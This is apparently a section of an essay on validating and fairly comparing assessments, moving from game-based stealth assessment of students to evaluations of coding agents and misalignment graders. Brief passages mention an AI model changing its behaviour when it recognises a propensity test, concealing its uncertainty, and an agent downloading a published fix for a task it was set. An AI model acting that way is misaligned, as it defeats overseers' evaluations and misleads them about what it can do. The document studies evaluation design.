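1. An independent institute recruits at least 50 agents, each a named model in a named harness, from several developers.
2. In the first month, it estimates each agent's repair skill from logs, replays or embedded tasks. It then fixes the estimates and publishes its predictions.
3. In the second month, every agent works alone on the same random sample of new bugs from private projects.
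4. Expert reviewers judge the repairs without knowing which agent wrote them, and check again two months later whether each one has held up.
5. The institute compares its predictions with those from a fixed benchmark.

The outcomes have to be new because an evaluator who adjusts a model to fit old results can make it look better than it is. The same applies to Rahimi and Shute's advice on improving a weak assessment. After replacing the poor observables, designers need to test the replacements on a new group of students.

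The estimate and the outcome also shouldn't share graders, tests or users. Suppose 40% of the variation in each score comes from repair skill, 30% from how well an agent's style suits the tests and 30% from unrelated errors. If both scores rely on the same tests, they will correlate at 0.70. With separate tests that suit different styles, the correlation will be 0.40. The extra agreement comes entirely from the shared tests, and more data wouldn't remove it.

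The number of agents matters more than the number of sessions. If the observed correlation is 0.50, the 95% confidence interval is:

| Agents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

A million sessions from 10 agents would make each agent's score precise but leave the first row almost unchanged. These intervals also assume that the agents are independent. Ten versions of one model, or one model in ten harnesses, provide less information than ten unrelated agents.

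The agents in the study should differ in ability about as much as those the buyer will choose among. If a measure correlates at 0.60 with outcomes across a wide range of agents, the correlation will be only about 0.35 in a group whose estimates are half as spread out. A study that includes very weak agents could therefore make the measure look more useful than it would be for choosing between two leading products.

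Step 5 is the hardest to do well. Suppose the log-based estimate correlates with the outcomes at 0.60, the benchmark correlates with them at 0.50, and the estimate and the benchmark correlate with each other at 0.60. With 50 agents, a difference that size could easily arise by chance. Even with about 200, a study would detect it only half the time, and there may not be 200 sufficiently different coding agents to test.

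The institute can avoid this problem by predicting whether each agent will fix each bug, as well as ranking the agents. It would register one probability of success based on the log and another based on the benchmark, then score both against the result, much as OpenAI scored its replay forecasts after release. The comparison would then use thousands of repairs, although results for the same agent or the same bug would still be related.

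A company with only one or two agents can use this approach too. If its estimate gives the agent an 80% chance of fixing each of 400 new and unrelated bugs, about 320 repairs should succeed. Fewer than 304 or more than 336 would be hard to attribute to chance. A result within that range would support using the estimate for that agent on that kind of bug, but the company would have to test more agents to learn whether its method can distinguish better agents from worse ones.

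## Checking fairness to students, users and compared models

An estimate can agree well with outside measures on average and still be wrong about one group. If girls who understand physics as well as boys score lower in a game, the correlation for the whole class may hardly change. Rahimi and colleagues treat this as a problem with validity as well as fairness, because the score then partly reflects something other than physics. One of their examples is a math score that depends on how well a student can use a mouse.

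### Why unequal averages do not show unfairness

Suppose students with high ability solve a task 80% of the time and students with low ability solve it 40% of the time, whichever group they belong to. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B have high ability, the groups' success rates are 68% and 52%. This gap comes from the groups' different shares of high-ability students, not from bias in the task, since equally able students succeed at the same rate in both groups. Rahimi and colleagues point out that a group with a history of discrimination may have had less access to resources, in which case the remedy is better access.

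*Differential item functioning* is different success on a task between groups that have equal ability in what is measured. To look for it, an evaluator can use the Mantel-Haenszel test. The evaluator sorts students by ability, for example by how many game levels they have solved, and compares the groups within each ability level. Suppose one task gives these results:

| Ability | Group A: succeeded | Group A: failed | Group B: succeeded | Group B: failed | Odds ratio |
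|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 1.56 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 1.71 |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio is group A's odds divided by group B's. To combine the two rows, the evaluator multiplies A's successes by B's failures in each row, divides by the 200 students in the row, and adds the results. The evaluator then does the same with A's failures and B's successes:

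common odds ratio = (40 × 70/200 + 80 × 30/200) / (60 × 30/200 + 20 × 70/200) = 26/16 ≈ 1.6

At equal ability, group A's odds of success are about 1.6 times group B's. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.05 to 2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone should check whether the task requires something that group B tends to lack and that the task isn't meant to measure. With half as many students and the same percentages, the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

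Overall success rates could have hidden this difference. If half of group A but three quarters of group B had high ability, both groups would succeed 60% of the time.

The test can also miss unfairness. If group A succeeded more often at low ability (40% against 30%) and less often at high ability (70% against 80%), the common odds ratio would be exactly 1, so the evaluator should also compare the groups at each ability level. The problem is worse if every level of a game rewards experience with video games. Experienced players then solve more levels, so the evaluator matches them with students who know more physics but play less. The groups' success rates look equal at each ability level, and no task stands out. Sorting students by an outside physics test would help if that test is fair.

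False alarms are likely when a game has many levels. An evaluator who checked all 74 levels of the earlier Physics Playground at the usual 5% threshold should expect about four to be flagged as unfair by chance.

### Small studies of fairness in games

Most of the evidence on fairness in stealth assessment comes from small groups of students. Gupta, Carpenter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Encoded Bias in Deep Learning-Based Stealth Assessment Models*, used data from 119 students who played Crystal Island, a game about a disease outbreak. Their model predicted each student's score on a later science test and the depth of their written reflections. The researchers measured bias by gender and gaming experience, tried several methods of reducing it, and examined how those methods affected accuracy. They conclude that the methods can produce fair models.

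They measured bias with *ABROCA*, which *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) describes as popular in research on learning data. ABROCA is based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of successful students a model identifies against the share of other students it wrongly includes, at every possible cutoff. The area under that curve is the AUROC. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves, so a value of 0 means the model separates successful students from others equally well in both groups.

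Any gap between the curves adds to ABROCA, whichever group it favors, so random gaps can't cancel out. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) warns that chance can therefore make a fair model look biased. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.75 in each of two groups of 60 students, half of whom do well on the test. The two measured AUROCs would differ by about 0.07 on average by chance, and ABROCA can't be smaller than that difference. In a sample of 119, a moderate ABROCA may be noise, and so may a drop in ABROCA after someone corrects the model.

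One safeguard is to shuffle the group labels many times and see how often the shuffled data produce an ABROCA as large as the real one. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track students' knowledge, shuffles the labels 200 times for each comparison. It also leaves out groups with fewer than 20 students and adjusts for having run 44 tests.

Even a precisely measured ABROCA of 0 doesn't rule out unfairness. If a model rated every girl 10 points too low, the girls' order among themselves and their ROC curve would stay the same. But a teacher who gave harder levels to everyone above a single cutoff would hold back girls who were ready for them. The Mantel-Haenszel test checks for unequal results at equal ability, so an evaluator would want both measures.

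The sample is small and narrow. *Enhancing stealth assessment in game-based learning through goal recognition* (Gupta, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes what appear to be the same 119 students. They were 13 or 14 years old, 51% were girls, and they came from two classroom studies. Splitting them evenly by both gender and gaming experience would leave about 30 in each group.

Other studies are encouraging but also limited:

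- Nietfeld, Shores and Hoffmann (2014), in *Self-Regulation and Gender Within a Game-Based Learning Environment*, found that girls did about as well as boys in a version of Crystal Island, although they had less gaming experience. The 130 students were all in eighth grade. Boys made better use of one tool that was critical for solving the mystery, so similar totals concealed a difference in one part of the game.
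- Kim, Knowles and colleagues (2023), in *Learning analytics application to examine validity and generalizability of game-based assessment*, found that a puzzle game measured spatial reasoning about as precisely for girls as for boys. Equal precision is useful, but a score can be equally precise for two groups and still be too low for one of them.
- Acosta and Henderson (2021) studied models that predict where visitors to a museum game direct their attention. Patterns of gender bias depended on which kinds of data the model used, and accuracy and ABROCA often pulled against each other. A designer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to make a model fairer.

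In collaborative games, a student's partners affect the evidence about that student. A quiet student may have nothing to add or may not get a chance to speak. Rahimi and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Acosta, Min and colleagues that offers a toolkit for finding and reducing bias in such games. The toolkit considers differences between groups, students' opportunities to learn, and circumstances that may put some groups at a disadvantage. Acosta and colleagues want designers to consider fairness at every stage of ECD instead of testing for bias at the end. This is sensible because designers can't tell from a log what a student would have done with a fair chance to speak. But proposing a toolkit doesn't show that using it leads to fair results.

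### A hiring game and two meanings of fairness

The largest study, *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* (Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues, 2023), analyzed 11,574 completed assessments, 10,924 of them from real job applicants. Three of the four authors were affiliated with HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, so they had an interest in a good result.

To build the scoring method, the researchers had 565 paid participants play two short games and take a conventional ability test, then trained a model to predict the test scores from the play. They also used data from 3,044 applicants to reduce differences in scores by age, gender and ethnicity. The resulting scores correlated at 0.5 with the ability test and at 0.68 with scores from a second sitting. The researchers report that the scoring stayed fair when they applied it to 3,107 other applicants.

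Testing the model on new people was right, but all 6,151 applications came from one pool, for entry-level and graduate jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The check therefore doesn't show how the scoring would work elsewhere. The sample used to develop the scoring also left out applicants who asked for accommodations or a different assessment, so the study provides little evidence about people whose disabilities affect how they play.

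Leutner and colleagues also used a different idea of fairness from the one behind differential item functioning, with measures that compare outcomes between groups. One measure, the adverse impact ratio, divides one group's selection rate by another's. If an employer would advance 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.8. To find out whether equally able applicants got equal scores, the researchers would also need an independent measure of each applicant's ability.

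These two kinds of fairness can conflict. In the first example in this section, equally able students had equal chances, but the groups still scored 68% and 52%. A designer could remove that gap only by treating equally able students differently. An employer might have good reason to do so, such as when the ability matters little for the job or the law limits how far selection rates may differ. An evaluator who calls a score "fair" should say which kind of fairness they checked.

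### Whether people should know

Critics object that assessing people without their awareness is sneaky and unethical. Rahimi and colleagues call this a myth because they don't use "stealth" to mean secrecy. They add that telling students what the system measures can build trust and motivation without making the results less valid.

Shute and Rahimi describe stealth assessment as invisible to learners. One attraction of hidden assessment is that people can't easily change their behavior to look good. A player who doesn't know what a game measures can't pick the flattering response, as someone filling in a personality questionnaire can.

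Disclosure therefore probably harms validity more for some constructs than for others. Knowing that a game measures physics doesn't help a student understand Newton's laws. But if students know that the game counts time on unsolved levels as persistence, they can raise their scores by leaving a hard level open without working on it. Similarly, recognizing a test doesn't give an AI model a capability it lacks, but the model can change its behavior when the test measures propensity.

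Rahimi and colleagues give no data for their claim that disclosure leaves validity intact. The hiring study partly supports it, since applicants played the games openly as part of their applications, and paid participants' scores still agreed moderately well with an ability test. But the study had no comparison group that played without knowing the purpose. Researchers could test the claim directly by telling a random half of a class what the game measures, then comparing how well each half's estimates agree with an outside test. The experiment should include both a construct that students could fake, such as persistence, and one they couldn't.

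Students who have been told about an assessment also haven't necessarily consented to it. A student whose whole class is playing can't easily refuse, and agreeing to one estimate doesn't imply agreeing to others. Researchers have used Physics Playground logs to estimate physics understanding, persistence and creativity. A family might be happy for a teacher to see the estimate of physics understanding but not want the school to keep the other two. Hidden estimates are also harder to justify as the stakes rise. Using one to choose a hint does little harm, but when one affects a grade, the student can't challenge evidence they never knew about.

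### Comparing AI models on equal terms

An unfair comparison of coding agents misleads buyers and can cost a developer sales, though it doesn't wrong the agents the way an unfair exam wrongs a student. Agents in live use have different users, tools and tasks, so their success rates can differ even if they are equally able. Reweighting the results can correct for a difference in the mix of tasks if that difference was recorded, but not for a difference in how many mistakes users notice.

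The conditions for a fair comparison depend on what the company is claiming. To compare two models, it should give both the same tasks, harness and permissions. To compare two products, it should let each model keep its own harness, because buyers will get that harness. If only one product can search the web, that is a legitimate advantage in everyday use, but not if the product uses it to download the published fix for the problem it was given.

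Rahimi and colleagues imagine a literature exam where some teachers find out in advance which Shakespeare play it will cover. Their students do better for reasons unrelated to how much they have learned. A benchmark is unfair in the same way if its answers are in one model's training data. Statistics are less useful for finding unfair tasks in AI evaluations, because the Mantel-Haenszel example used 400 students and there aren't 400 independent coding agents. Evaluators mostly have to read the tasks and check for leaks.

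The grader can also favor some models over others. Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four developers by having each answer the same 10,000 openings from WildChat, so users and tasks did not differ between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without being told which model had written it. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, acknowledge that this judge may rate other OpenAI models more favorably because its policies are similar to theirs.

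Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. That shows the ranking is reliable, but two judges from the same company could share a preference. Better evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that uses invented conversations. Both methods covered 11 models, and they ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. However, Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates, and they suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality.

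The openings may also favor some models. The earlier replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so OpenAI's newer models were continuing their predecessors' conversations. It is unclear whether this helped them, but an evaluator could find out by using only first messages, which contain no earlier replies.

Human labels for each developer's replies would show whether the grader is biased, provided the raters don't know who wrote them. Suppose each of two developers has 1,000 acceptable replies and 100 bad ones:

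| | Grader's own developer | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies flagged | 40 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Bad replies flagged | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| **Reported failure rate** | **10.0%** | **15.5%** |

The two developers' models are equally good, but the rival's appears to fail about 50% more often. Giving both models the same prompts wouldn't remove this apparent difference.

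### Users whose conversations are missing

A comparison can be fair to every model and still serve some users badly. Suppose an agent fails on 30% of tasks for 2% of its users and on 10% for everyone else. The overall failure rate is 10.4%. If nobody in the smaller group shares their conversations, the measured rate is 10.0%, and a developer choosing between two versions of the agent would have no reason to suspect a problem.

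The evaluator has to sample the group more heavily than its share of conversations, because a proportional sample would include too few to estimate the group's failure rate precisely. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 from the group. If the agent failed in 6 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the group's failure rate would run from about 15% to 52%. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take more than 300 conversations from the group.

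OpenAI's main replay study left out conversations with attached files, so its forecasts may not hold for someone who mostly asks about spreadsheets. Sheahan and Carroll note that WildChat's volunteers might be less likely to share sensitive uses. The WildChat forecasts were better than Sheahan and Carroll expected, but they were forecasts of average rates across all users, which can be accurate even when the forecast for a small group is far off.

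The Mantel-Haenszel calculation can also compare groups of users. In the worked example, low and high ability could become hard and easy bugs, and the two groups of students could become programmers who write bug reports in English and in Portuguese. The same counts would then mean that, for bugs of equal difficulty, the agent's odds of success are about 1.6 times as high with English reports as with Portuguese ones.

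A lower success rate on Portuguese bug reports would show unequal service but not its cause. The Portuguese reports might contain less detail, or the agent might understand Portuguese less well. To find out which, the company could translate a sample of reports in both directions and have the agent attempt each bug twice, once from each version. If the success rate depends on the language and not on who wrote the report, the developer should fix the agent.

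Such checks require knowing which group each person belongs to. The hiring applicants supplied demographic information when they applied, but a coding log rarely records a user's age, ethnicity or disability. Collecting those details would allow the fairness check but make the log more intrusive. The company could start with features already in the log, such as language or type of project, and invite users to give demographic details in a separate survey. A voluntary survey would again miss some people, so the company would need to word a finding of no difference carefully.

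### Consent, privacy and access to the data

The most representative data tends to come from different sources than the data with the clearest consent. WildChat's contributors explicitly agreed to let researchers collect and publish their conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI's private data covers far more of its current users. Sheahan and Carroll state that the company removed identifying details in line with its privacy policy and published only totals and statistical comparisons. Collecting data under such a policy gives a more representative sample than asking for volunteers, but many users may not know that the policy applies to them.

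A user who consents to one use of a session log hasn't necessarily consented to others. A programmer might accept a developer grading the session automatically, but not a person reading it, the developer training on it or researchers publishing it. Coding logs are also harder to anonymize than casual chat, because the code may identify a company or contain passwords. Logs can also include details about customers, who never agreed to any of these uses.

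The company testing its agent could also use the logs to assess its programmers, since they show who writes vague bug reports, who accepts changes without reading them and who needs the most help. Programmers are even less free than students to refuse to be recorded. If they suspect that managers will use the logs in performance reviews, they may stop asking the agent basic questions or take their hardest bugs elsewhere, which will make the logs less useful for judging the agent. The company should tell programmers what it records, keep the agent's evaluation separate from staff reviews, and limit who can read individual sessions.

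Because of privacy, developers also hold the best evidence about their own products. Sheahan and Carroll observe that laboratories usually can't share real conversations with academics, safety organizations or one another. A developer's published failure rate therefore reflects its own users and usually its own grader, so comparing it with a rival's rate is unfair.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error of their WildChat forecasts for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For one category, concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can't easily tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing its reasoning. Outside evaluators can therefore check many visible failures with public data, but they are at a disadvantage when a claim concerns what a model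 knew.

Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers test open datasets collected with consent against their private data and publish how well the two agree. They also want public collections of longer conversations in which models use tools. Outsiders could then run evaluations without seeing private conversations, but they would still have to trust the developer's account of how well the public data match the private data.

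An independent auditor could reduce that need for trust. The auditor would choose the sampling rule and the grader, the developer would run both on its private logs, and only the totals would leave the company. The auditor would also need to inspect a small random sample under a confidentiality agreement, or the developer could omit inconvenient conversations unnoticed. If several developers used the same rule and grader, the auditor could publish each one's failure rates by type of task and group of users. Differences in users would still affect the comparison, but readers could see which users each rate described.
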